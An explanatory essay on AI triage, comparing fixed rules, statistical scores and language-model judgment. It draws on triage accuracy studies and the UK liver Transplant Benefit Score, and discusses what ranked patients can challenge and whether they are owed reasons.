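# What AI triage systems owe the people they rank when judgment replaces rules

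## What triage is, and how a model does it by judgment

Triage is the practice of deciding who comes first, who waits and who goes without when there is not enough for everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and military surgeons gave it its medical meaning. Emergency departments do it, as do universities with more applicants than places, housing agencies with more homeless households than flats, and companies whose support staff cannot answer every message the same day. A plumber who fixes a burst pipe before a dripping tap is also doing triage.

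Every triage has a deciding body, the institution that runs it and is responsible for it whatever tool it uses. The ranked persons are the patients, applicants or claimants being put in order. Deciding bodies have long sorted people by a mix of written criteria and human assessment. Some now give part of the work to a language model, which reads a whole file and returns a score or a ranking.

### Rules, standards, discretion and model judgment

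A rule is a criterion, fixed in advance, that settles the outcome once someone knows the facts. A swimming pool applies a rule when it turns away children under eight who come without an adult. Hospitals also use rules, some of which involve more arithmetic. *Emergency Centre Organization and Automated Triage System* (2008) describes the one at Johannesburg General Hospital, where a nurse measured each patient's vital signs and looked up the points for each in a table. A systolic blood pressure of 90, a heart rate of 105 and a breathing rate of 18 each earned one point, and a temperature of 39°C earned two. The total, five in this example, determined the patient's triage colour. The nurse could then change the colour because of bleeding or localised pain, so even this system left some room for judgment.

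A standard is a criterion, such as "clinical need", that someone has to assess afresh in each case. A lease that requires the tenant to keep the garden tidy sets a standard, and two honest people can disagree about whether the same garden is tidy. Much of medical triage is closer to applying a standard than a rule. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which emergency nurses use to place patients at one of five levels, structures the assessment, but the nurse still has to make it.

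Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. A parking officer has discretion if she may cancel a fine because the driver's car broke down, but not if she must issue the fine regardless. Having discretion differs from applying a standard, because a standard fixes what the decision-maker has to assess, while discretion means that the law leaves more than one outcome open after the assessment.

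Model judgment is a ranking or score that a language model produces from the whole file without a fixed formula. A landlord who pastes forty enquiries into a chatbot and asks for the five most reliable tenants gets a model judgment, because the landlord never defined "reliable" and the chatbot has no table of points for it. The chatbot doesn't have discretion in the legal sense, since any power to choose belongs to the landlord, who exercises it by acting on the list.

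A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and then on instructions paired with good responses, until it can answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Many current models write out intermediate steps before the answer. People call these steps the model's reasoning, and they often read like a clinician thinking aloud. The model generates them by the same process as the answer, and it is hard to determine whether they accurately describe how the answer came about.

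Public discussion often uses "AI" to mean fixed rules, language models, and a third kind of tool that lies between them, the statistical score. A statistical score is a formula that weights inputs such as age, heart rate and earlier admissions, using weights that a computer has fitted to past cases. The deciding body may keep the formula secret, and the formula may be very complicated, but it exists and takes the same listed inputs for everyone. A language model also contains billions of numbers, but none of them is the weight given to pain or to time spent waiting. This difference matters a good deal for what a ranked person can later challenge.

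### From the file to the ranked list

Suppose a hospital skin clinic has sixty referral letters and twelve appointments this week, and uses a language model to rank the letters.

The model first receives the patient's file, which may hold the family doctor's letter, a medication list and some test results. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models emergency cases, each with vital signs, the main complaint, medication history and demographic details. A fact that nobody wrote down has no influence on what follows, so this is the first point at which a human check is worth having. For example, a clerk can send back an incomplete letter before the model ranks the patient.

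The model receives instructions along with the file. These typically list aims without weights: put the patients with the greatest clinical need first, and take into account the risk of deterioration, pain and time already spent waiting. They don't specify how to weigh a month's wait against a suspicious mole, but the model's outputs imply a weighting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to infer such implicit weights from a model's answers, for the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. The researchers ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for its recommendation. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its estimate exceeds 10% behaves as though one missed emergency were as bad as nine false alarms. A threshold of 25% would make it three, and the clinic may never have chosen either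 figure.

Small changes in the wording of a question can change how accurately a model triages patients. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test on 300 triage notes with the question "Does the patient require immediate care?", where only the most severe ESI level counted as a yes. Five of the model configurations got exactly 200 right. When the researchers added to the question that urgent and non-urgent patients did not count, one model's accuracy on the same patients rose from 71.3% to 96.7%. Whoever drafts and approves the instructions therefore makes a decision about all sixty people at once, and review by a second person probably does more good at this stage than at any later one.

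Next the model assesses the files, commonly in one of two ways. In the simpler one, it takes each file alone and returns a number or a category such as "urgent". In the other, it takes two files at a time and returns the one that should go first. Sixty letters make 1,770 pairs, and the 500 patients in the emergency sample that Pokharel and colleagues ranked make 124,750. Pokharel and colleagues had the models compare a random 40% of their pairs.

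An ordinary program then turns the answers into a list. If the model gave individual scores, the program only has to sort them and break ties. Pairwise answers have to be combined, and the simplest method is to count how many comparisons each file won. Rank Centrality, the method that Pokharel and colleagues used, models a walker who keeps moving from file to file, tending towards files that won their comparisons, and ranks each file by the share of time the walker spends there. Pairwise answers need such a method because they can run in a circle, with patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The program has to break the circle somewhere, which puts one of the three at a disadvantage.

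The number of appointments sets the cutoff. If a clinic has twelve, the twelfth letter gets one and the thirteenth does not, however little separates them. If a doctor falls ill and the clinic loses two slots, the eleventh and twelfth patients drop out although nothing about them has changed. A clinician usually checks the list at this point, but one who confirms only the top twelve may never open the letter in forty-fifth place, where a serious mistake would be.

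The last step is the rationale, a few sentences explaining the patient's rank. The clinic may take it from the reasoning the model wrote before the score, or ask for it in a new request once the list is complete, in which case the model writes reasons for a result that already exists. A human may edit the rationale before sending it, or send it unread.

Some tools skip this step entirely. A decision model, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) defines the type, takes in a text and a question with a closed list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. The company TypeSafe announced a prominent one, Jev, in September 2026, and a public leaderboard already lists about 150 similar models. Many of these are language models with a different output stage, so their scores count as model judgment too. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*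 (2026) spells out what Jev's users receive: a label, the probabilities and a confidence score, with no rationale. The confidence score comes from the largest probability *p* and the number of options *K*:

*c* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the level it chooses out of five urgency levels, its confidence is 0.5. A patient who learned this number would know how strongly the model leaned towards "non-urgent", but not why.

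### Deployments and plans in 2026

AI triage is furthest along in medicine, where statistical scores have the longest record. One such score, TriageGO, uses information taken at arrival to estimate how likely a patient is to become critically ill. It then suggests a triage level to the nurse, who can overrule it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TriageGO's economics at several sites in the United States. Levin and Steinhart both work at Danaher Diagnostics, a commercial firm. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a separate evaluation of an AI triage aid by Taylor and colleagues. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified the patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

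According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published in July 2026, an AI triage tool in the NHS App will reach more than 200,000 patients in England within twelve months and all users by April 2028. The tool asks questions that adapt to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP appointment, a pharmacy or self-care advice, or passes information to clinicians so that they can prioritise. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a clinician reviewing a summary before the patient hears back by phone or text message. The two descriptions do not quite match. If the tool can direct a patient to self-care on its own, that patient may go through triage without a clinician reviewing the case.

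NHS England did not say in its announcement whether the tool uses a rule, a score or a language model. Patients cannot tell from using the app, because its adaptive questions could come from a fixed decision tree as easily as from a language model. The evidence so far is one pilot at a Sussex practice, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool or whether the demand moved online. A shorter phone queue also does not show that the right patients got the early appointments.

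Another British project, Care Navigator LLM, definitely uses a language model. The software company OneAdvanced and the chip maker NVIDIA trained it on pseudonymised requests from NHS patients and have completed a pilot, according to TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026). In the pilot it beat a control group of GPs at categorising requests, which is a narrower task than deciding which of two sick people should go first.

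In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began scoring doctoral applicants with GRADE, a formula it had fitted to its own past admission decisions. Reviewers used the score to decide how closely to read each file. The department dropped GRADE in 2020. In 2025, Virginia Tech announced that an AI score would replace one of the two human readers of applicants' short essays, and that another person would step in if the AI and human scores differed by more than two points. Applicants cannot tell whether a language model or older essay-scoring software produces such a score.

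Public agencies have mostly relied on points and statistics. Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness records from St. Louis from 2021 to 2024, which include total scores from the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire with fixed points. In practice, the total was used to prioritise households. Many communities used the questionnaire for years, though it has since fallen out of favour. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) explain that the tools used in child welfare are largely statistical predictions of risk. Working with a large Canadian agency, they tested a language model on caseworkers' notes, though not to rank anyone. The model could help track whether families were meeting agreed goals, but it missed the turns in a case that take a social worker's judgment to see, which were what staff most wanted help with.

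Commercial support often combines the types. Zendesk's help-desk software predicts the topic and tone of each incoming message, and the company using it can then write ordinary rules based on those predictions, such as one that moves angry cancellation requests to the front. Decision models are obvious candidates for the prediction step because some have been fast and accurate in early tests. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, ran eleven configurations on 1,000 English and Chinese cases. One was 99.4% accurate on classification and routing, and its median response time across all tasks was under a tenth of a second. But *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) finds that most such models seldom choose the "none of these" option. Several recognised only 6–27% of the requests that fitted no category, against 85% for the general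 language model Gemini-3.8-Flash. When a model misses such a request, it gives it a confident but wrong label, and the customer ends up in the wrong queue.

### How accurate the systems are

The widest recent survey is a systematic review by Ashour and El-Banna (2026), which gathered 27 comparative studies of AI-assisted and remote triage from 2010 to 2025. They could pool four of these, all on adults in emergency departments, and got an AUC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In four studies with a direct comparison, the AI-assisted model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

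These are good results for ordering patients in general, but they don't measure how a system performs at the cutoff a hospital would use. Ashour and El-Banna also stress that the studies had little external validation and have not shown better patient outcomes. Their scenario model projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, and 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there are three or four extra false alarms for each additional illness caught, and each false alarm moves another patient back in the queue.

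Language models that advise the public directly have done worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers tested each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The service recommended too little urgency in 52% of the true emergencies. The cases were invented and models have changed since, but the service had millions of users at launch.

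The newest figures come from *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026), a test of 16 decision models on 233 synthetic and 10,000 real cases from symptom-assessment apps. The best model triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly. On the real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%, which is weaker evidence because the algorithm may be wrong where the two differ. The models did better when they only had to judge whether a case was an emergency. Given demographics, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUC of 0.87 and, with a 5% margin of error, could settle the question for about half of users. Bontrup concludes that decision models should not replace existing triage engines but could shorten the questionnaire for people whose cases are clear early.

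## What can be challenged under a rule and under a judgment

Accuracy figures describe how a triage system performs over hundreds or thousands of people, but a patient who thinks her own place is wrong needs to point to a specific fault that someone has the power to correct. The faults she can point to depend heavily on whether a rule or a judgment produced the list.

### Four ways to challenge a formula

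A hypothetical clinic has two appointments and five patients. It publishes its scoring formula: three points for each level of severity (0 to 3), two points for each month past the target wait, and four points if the patient cannot work.

| Patient | Severity | Months past target | Can work | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 3 | 1 | yes | 11 |
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | yes | 9 |
| Ana | 2 | 1 | yes | 8 |
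| Idris | 1 | 0 | no | 7 |
| Mei | 1 | 1 | yes | 5 |

Tom and Ruth get the appointments. But Ana gave up her job at a bakery in March because she can no longer stand for a whole shift, and her record still lists her as working. She can challenge the ranking on the ground of wrong facts, using a letter from her employer or doctor, which she can get herself. The correction gives her 12 points and puts her first, Tom drops to second, and Ruth loses her appointment. If the clinic also publishes the lowest score that earned an appointment, Ana can tell in advance that her complaint is worth making, and Mei can tell that one more month of waiting would take her only to 7 points.

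The second ground for a challenge is that the rule was applied wrongly. Suppose the clinic has the right facts, but a clerk adds two points instead of four for being unable to work. Anyone with the formula, the inputs and the total can redo the sum. The clinic holds the inputs and the total, so Ana has to be able to see them to check it.

A patient can also argue that the rule itself is invalid, because it is unlawful or defeats its own purpose. For example, a retired patient may never get the four points for being unable to work, even if pain keeps him at home, because he has no job. He can challenge the rule without disputing his record or the arithmetic. His evidence is the text of the formula and figures on how older patients fare under it, which the clinic holds. If he wins, the order may change for everyone.

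The last ground for a challenge is a missing exception. Mei is the only carer for a disabled son whom she can no longer lift, and the formula gives no points for that. She can easily prove her circumstances, but the proof helps her only if the clinic can depart from the formula, as the law often requires public bodies to be able to do. American liver transplantation has a formal route for such cases. Its usual score, MELD, estimates how urgently a patient needs a liver. According to *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, published by the US organ transplant network (OPTN), a hospital that thinks the score misstates a patient's urgency can ask a national review board for a different one.

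### The Transplant Benefit Score

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a much more complicated formula to decide which adult on the national waiting list gets the first offer of most livers from donors who die by brain-stem criteria. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the public body that runs organ donation, explains how it works. Whenever a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor:

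score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, but the formula counts survival only up to five years because its developers did not have ready access to longer follow-up data. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why this lowers younger patients' scores. Most patients of any age survive for five years after a transplant, but younger patients are more likely to survive much of that time without one. The subtraction therefore gives them a smaller benefit, and the formula leaves out the decades they might gain after the fifth year.

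In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, median predicted survival for patients aged 60 or over was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. The median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger, although the two groups were equally ill on a standard measure of liver disease.

People outside the scheme noticed the problem first. A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Later, a 31-year-old patient named Sarah Meredith learned of the score by accident. As Narayanan and colleagues recount from a *Financial Times* investigation, her doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal. She then found a web calculator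 built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and could see how the score treated younger patients without having to understand the statistics.

Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, found a stranger fault by changing one fact about simulated patients with chronic liver disease and comparing the results. When they added liver cancer, the chance of an offer fell, because the formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. Among real patients in the first three years, those with cancer were 1.58 times as likely to leave the list through death or deterioration. The formula uses separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, so someone reading only the weights could easily miss the problem.

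The scheme has also had more ordinary faults. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that an untested change in September 2019 affected how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver, and that staff removed it after eight days. This was a wrong application of the rule, and patients had almost no chance of spotting it because they don't see the list that the computer generates for each donor. Wrong facts are also hard for patients to spot. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* requires hospitals to send accurate, regular updates on their patients. If a hospital fails to send a new blood result, its patient may rank too low without knowing that anything is missing.

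Enough of the formula was public for specialists to rebuild it, but it was still unclear to patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups complain that the weight given to each variable is not clear. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a liver disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties and thirties. The official policy lists the 22 variables but not their weights.

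In the scheme's defence, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years while survival after transplant did not suffer. Death rates also evened out across age groups. These results are important, but they don't answer the younger patients' complaint that the formula leaves out most of what they stand to gain. The complaint has had some effect. An official review drafted in 2025 recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, introduce appeals and provide a score calculator. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to that draft, calls the calculator "a prerequisite to the effective function of any appeal mechanism". By the end of the year the review was complete and ready to implement, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

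### Ranks depend on other people's files

If Ana's clinic corrects her place by moving her up, Ruth loses an appointment, although nobody has found anything wrong in Ruth's file. A council, by contrast, can cancel one driver's parking fine without changing anyone else's.

An error in Ruth's record can also deprive Ana of an appointment. Suppose Ana's record was right, but Ruth is two months late rather than three. Ruth's true score is 7, so Ana, with her original 8, should have had the second appointment. Ana could not find this error in her own file, and the clinic has good reasons not to show her Ruth's.

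The effect of a correction depends as much on the number of appointments as on either file. If there are three, Ana gets one even without her correction, so a patient can be right about an error and gain nothing from correcting it. If there is only one, her correction displaces Tom instead of Ruth.

Liver patients have no single lasting rank to challenge, because the computer makes a new list for every donor and includes only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight. A random draw also sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for patients with less typical conditions. Across all organs, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* reports about four or five donors a day, with roughly 3.5 organs each, and 7,400 people waiting in March 2024.

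A score is easier to check than a rank, since it doesn't depend on who else is waiting. If the deciding body gives people their own score and the cutoff, they can check most of what concerns them while learning little about anyone else. They still can't find errors in other people's files, so the deciding body has to look for those itself.

### When the model returns only an order

Suppose the clinic drops the formula, gives the five referral letters to a language model and asks it to rank the patients by need. The model returns the same order as before: Tom, Ruth, Ana, Idris, Mei. But Ana no longer has a score or any idea how close she came.

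Ana can still correct a fact. If the clinic changes her letter to say that she cannot work and runs the model again, she may move up to first or second, or stay third. Under the formula, 12 points was the right answer, but here nobody has settled how much being unable to work should count, so no rank is right in that sense. The model can also rank the same letters differently on a second run, so a change in Ana's rank may not be due to the correction. To find out, the clinic would have to run both versions of her letter many times and compare the results.

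Under a judgment, Ana can rarely argue that the rule was applied wrongly, because there is no published calculation to redo. Instead of challenging the rule itself, she would have to challenge the instruction to rank by need, which is too general to be obviously wrong. Her remaining objections are the kinds people make to human judgment.

| Ground | How it could arise for Ana | Evidence | Who holds it |
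|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant factor | Her doctor's clumsy English lowered her place | Repeated runs in which only the wording changes | The clinic or its supplier |
| Ignored factor | A paragraph about night pain made no difference | Repeated runs with and without the paragraph | The clinic or its supplier |
| Absurd weighing | A patient with a trivial complaint came ahead of her | Both patients' letters | The clinic |
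| Unequal treatment | A patient just like her came first last week | Earlier letters and rankings | The clinic |
| Unfair procedure | The clinic ranked the letters before her test results arrived, although she had sent them in time | The log of the run and proof of when she sent them | The clinic and Ana |

Ana has part of the evidence for the last of these and very little for the rest. The same would be true if a consultant had sorted the letters by hand. The model's one advantage is that the clinic can run it again with a single sentence changed, whereas a consultant would remember the first letter. This helps Ana only if the clinic has kept the same version of the model and is willing to run the test.

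A challenge for absurd weighing is particularly hard to win. Ana has the more severe condition and cannot work, while Ruth has waited two months longer. Sensible clinicians could put either first, so Ana would lose this challenge even if most of them would have chosen her.

Unequal treatment is hard to prove for a different reason: two patients are rarely alike enough to compare. Some American liver patients avoid this problem because they register at two hospitals, so the same patient is assessed twice. OPTN (2025) records a complaint that such a patient can receive a different exception score at each hospital. The person who complained wanted the score to depend on the risk of illness and death, regardless of which hospital or group of reviewers handled the request.

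### The mixed design

The clinic could have the model read each letter and give a severity level from 0 to 3 and a yes or no on whether the patient can work, with the sentence that supports each. A simple program could then count the months from the dates, and the published formula could rank the patients.

Ana then receives a short statement: severity 2, one month past target, able to work, 8 points, cutoff 9. She can see the wrong entry, and correcting it brings her score back to 12. If she disputes her severity, she is challenging a judgment, but a small one. A doctor can reassess that single question without opening the other four letters, and everyone knows that level 3 would give her 11 points, which is above the cutoff.

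This design has weaknesses. "Cannot work" is unclear if Ana could manage four hours a day at a till. The model may also give a higher severity level to a patient whose doctor writes persuasively, and the formula would then include a biased number. And Mei still gets no points for her son. The clinic could let a named clinician add up to four points for other circumstances, with a written reason. That would help Mei, but two clinicians might treat the same circumstances differently, which is what the American patients complain about.

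Somebody also has to choose the weights. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion within an institution more than it removes it. In the mixed design, much of that discretion moves from the clinicians who used to sort the letters to the committee that writes the formula and the person who tells the model what counts as severity 3.

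When a committee changes a published weight, people can calculate the effect. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the US agency that oversees organ transplantation, describes a proposal to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% of a lung patient's score. Placement efficiency depends on the distance between the donor and transplant hospitals. Every other part's weight would be multiplied by 85/90, so a part that had counted for 25% would count for about 23.6%. A patient who relied on that part could object before the change took effect. If a clinic instead adds a sentence about travel distance to a model's instructions, nobody can calculate the effect this way.

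### Does judgment shrink what people can contest?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. To win a challenge, a ranked person has to show that the decision differs from the one the deciding body should have made.
2. A published rule and the facts of the case fix one correct result, so anyone who has both can show the difference.
3. A standard and the same facts leave several acceptable results.
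4. Under a standard, the person therefore has to show that the result was outside the acceptable range, or that something went wrong in reaching it.
5. The deciding body holds most of the evidence for either.

It follows that a person could prove some mistakes under a rule that she could not prove under a judgment.

The second premise is true of Ana's clinic but only partly true of the liver scheme, where patients had a rule and still couldn't tell what their score should be. A rule helps the people it ranks only if it is simple and public. The fifth premise depends on choices that a deciding body can change, for example by releasing letters with the names removed or by agreeing to run tests. The third and fourth would remain true however much was disclosed, and the argument depends mostly on them. Goldsmith and Yang make a related point about auditors, who find it harder to apply uniform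 checks when officials fit each decision to its circumstances.

The main reply is that rules also lead to mistakes, which people then cannot challenge. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, and no generalisation fits every case. A restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance keeps out a quiet guide dog and lets in a man who shouts into his phone. The ban is over-inclusive in the first case and under-inclusive in the second. On Schauer's account, following a rule means accepting some bad results, because an owner who ignored the ban whenever it failed to serve its purpose would no longer be following a rule.

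Under the rule, Mei has no grounds for complaint by the first two premises, because her record is accurate and the clinic has added it up correctly. Yet her case may be the most pressing of the five. If someone ranks the letters by judgment, her son is part of the case, and she can object that the person ignored a relevant factor if they overlook him.

The liver scheme provides some evidence for this reply. Hospitals still choose for themselves who receives most livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support calls this arrangement "a lifeline for some PSC patients", because it has given clinicians some scope to make up for these patients' disadvantage under the national formula. The charity wants the arrangement to stay until a revised scheme has proved fair. It also wants a transparent score and an appeals process, because its members want to be able to check the formula as well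 as have a doctor who can depart from it when it puts them at a disadvantage.

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow offered a different answer to the over-inclusiveness problem in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Kaplow also pointed out that rules can be complex, and that people who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

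So the clinic could add three points for carers. But it can only add factors somebody has thought of, and each addition makes the formula harder for patients to check. At 22 facts, the liver score was already too complex for the doctors Meredith asked. Language models also change the costs that Kaplow compared. Clinicians used to spend a great deal of time assessing ten thousand letters one by one, and a model can now do it cheaply. That weakens the case for rules as a way to save money, but it doesn't help a patient prove a mistake.

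Ana's complaint is about a plain fact, so replacing the formula with a bare order leaves her worse off. The mixed design restores what she had. Mei gains from a bare order only if the model gives weight to her son, and she has no way to tell, because she could be ranked fifth whether or not it does. She would do better with the formula and a clinician who can make an exception and has to write down why.

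## Why a ranked person might be owed reasons

Mei, whom the model ranked last of five, could ask the clinic why. Whether the law requires the clinic to answer depends on the country and on who runs the clinic. The moral question is separate, since people often owe each other reasons that no court would order. A man who cancels dinner with a friend an hour beforehand owes her an explanation, but he doesn't owe a gym one for throwing away its leaflet.

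### What people can do with an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases the duty on informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue one's interests within the institutions that have power over one's life. This includes having a say in the rules, as the liver patients' group did when it objected to the five-year limit. It also includes adapting to the rules, as a pupil does by taking chemistry because medical schools require it, and getting mistakes corrected, as Ana wants to do with her employment record.

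Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit needs a justification, because it is a burden on them and sometimes on other people. Her argument goes as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has serious power over their prospects and they cannot realistically avoid it.
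2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can give these explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Her example of the threat comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 set out to identify its weakest teachers with a complex, proprietary model. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

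The third step needs the most defence, because a person might be able to fight a decision with evidence alone. Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint using only that score as evidence. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who knows only that she scored "red" can't tell whether the test was a sensible way to choose shop assistants unless she knows why the employer thought it was.

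Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people general explanations, which cover the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and what tends to produce the outcome those people want. Institutions don't usually owe an account of how a particular decision was made. She points to an Australian system that sent mistaken welfare debt notices because it assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, seasonal workers could see what had gone wrong in their own cases.

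This works less well for model judgment. The clinic can state its rule, "greatest clinical need first", but Mei would learn almost nothing from it. Vredenburgh concedes in a footnote that rules may be a poor guide to individual outcomes where decision-makers have more discretion, and that people can then plan with causal information instead. Mei might learn from that information what kinds of patient tend to get appointments, but not whether her son counted as one of them.

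### Respect and legitimate power

Suppose Mei's place is right and she has no wish to reform the clinic, so she could do nothing with an explanation. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, would still see something wrong with refusing her one. They argue that giving a person reasons is part of treating her as someone who can understand and judge what others do to her. They imagine an official who turns down a man's claim for benefits and, when he asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. All of this may be true, but the man still doesn't know why she turned down his claim.

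Sarid and Ben-Zvi write about public agencies, which have the force of the state behind them. They also treat the lack of reasons as a drawback that better predictions may often outweigh. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, locate the wrong earlier, in how the decision is made. They argue that decision-makers owe people consideration, a duty that covers both what decision-makers know and how they act, and that using an opaque system can breach it. A clinic that feeds Mei's letter into a model and posts her the result may never have considered her.

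The philosopher Seth Lazar is more concerned with the public. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that this argument holds even if the system produces the best possible outcomes. But Lazar's argument doesn't obviously require a letter to Mei. A clinic could largely satisfy him by publishing how it ranks patients and defending its choices in public.

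### An oracle and a lottery

Suppose the clinic acquires an oracle that always ranks patients correctly, but without giving reasons. Everyone knows it is infallible, and it ranks Mei fifth.

Mei has no mistake to correct, so part of Vredenburgh's case doesn't apply to her. But she still can't plan, because she doesn't know whether she would move up if her own condition got worse or if she lost the carer who helps at weekends. That means she can't sensibly decide whether to borrow money for private treatment. She also has no say in what "correct" means. Judging it correct to put a carer fifth depends on some view about the importance of carers, and nobody at the clinic can state or defend that view.

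The clinic is like a student who has copied the answers from the back of a textbook and can't show why they are right. The clinic can tell Mei with complete confidence that she belongs in fifth place, but the only reason it can give is that the oracle is always right.

Most patients would probably still choose the oracle over doctors who explain themselves well but miss some cancers. That fits Sarid and Ben-Zvi's view that giving no reasons is a drawback which accuracy can outweigh. But no real clinic can offer patients this choice, because even good triage tools put some patients in the wrong order.

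Now suppose the clinic puts the five names in a hat and draws two, and Ana loses. She may be bitterly disappointed, but she is unlikely to ask what the clinic had against her. She knew the rule and her 40% chance, and she could have watched the draw.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's account helps explain why a lottery seems less objectionable than an unexplained ranking by a model. Sometimes an agency has no reason to favour one option over another and chooses on some other ground, such as the need to decide quickly. It then has no reasons about the individual to withhold. A model's ranking depends on what is in the letters, so the clinic has something to explain and fails to explain it.

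People do ask why a lottery was held at all. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think a random process could be justifiable for allocating scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for allocating organs in ordinary circumstances. Ana could make the same complaint about the hat, because her condition is more severe than Ruth's and the draw ignored that.

A language model that ranks the same letters differently each time it runs is partly a lottery too. It is worse than an open lottery because nobody knows the odds and the clinic presents the result as an assessment of need. If two letters are too close to separate, the clinic would do better to draw lots and say so than to invent a reason for ranking one higher.

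### The double standard

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object that people hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. A consultant who sorts sixty letters can't report what happened in her brain, and people often give mistaken accounts of their own motives. On this view, if patients accept her list, it is unclear why an opaque model should be more of a threat to them.

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation covers human decisions as well as automated ones. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the court has no computers and Josef K. never learns the charge against him. On her argument, a consultant who ranks patients owes them explanations too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that patients want to know which facts the consultant took to count in favour of her decision, not how her brain produced it. She can usually tell them, in terms that another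 doctor can assess. In 2023 Sarid and Ben-Zvi could add that inscrutable algorithms reveal no such reasons. Language models now write fluent reasons on request, so the contrast between consultant and algorithm depends on whether those reasons are the real ones.

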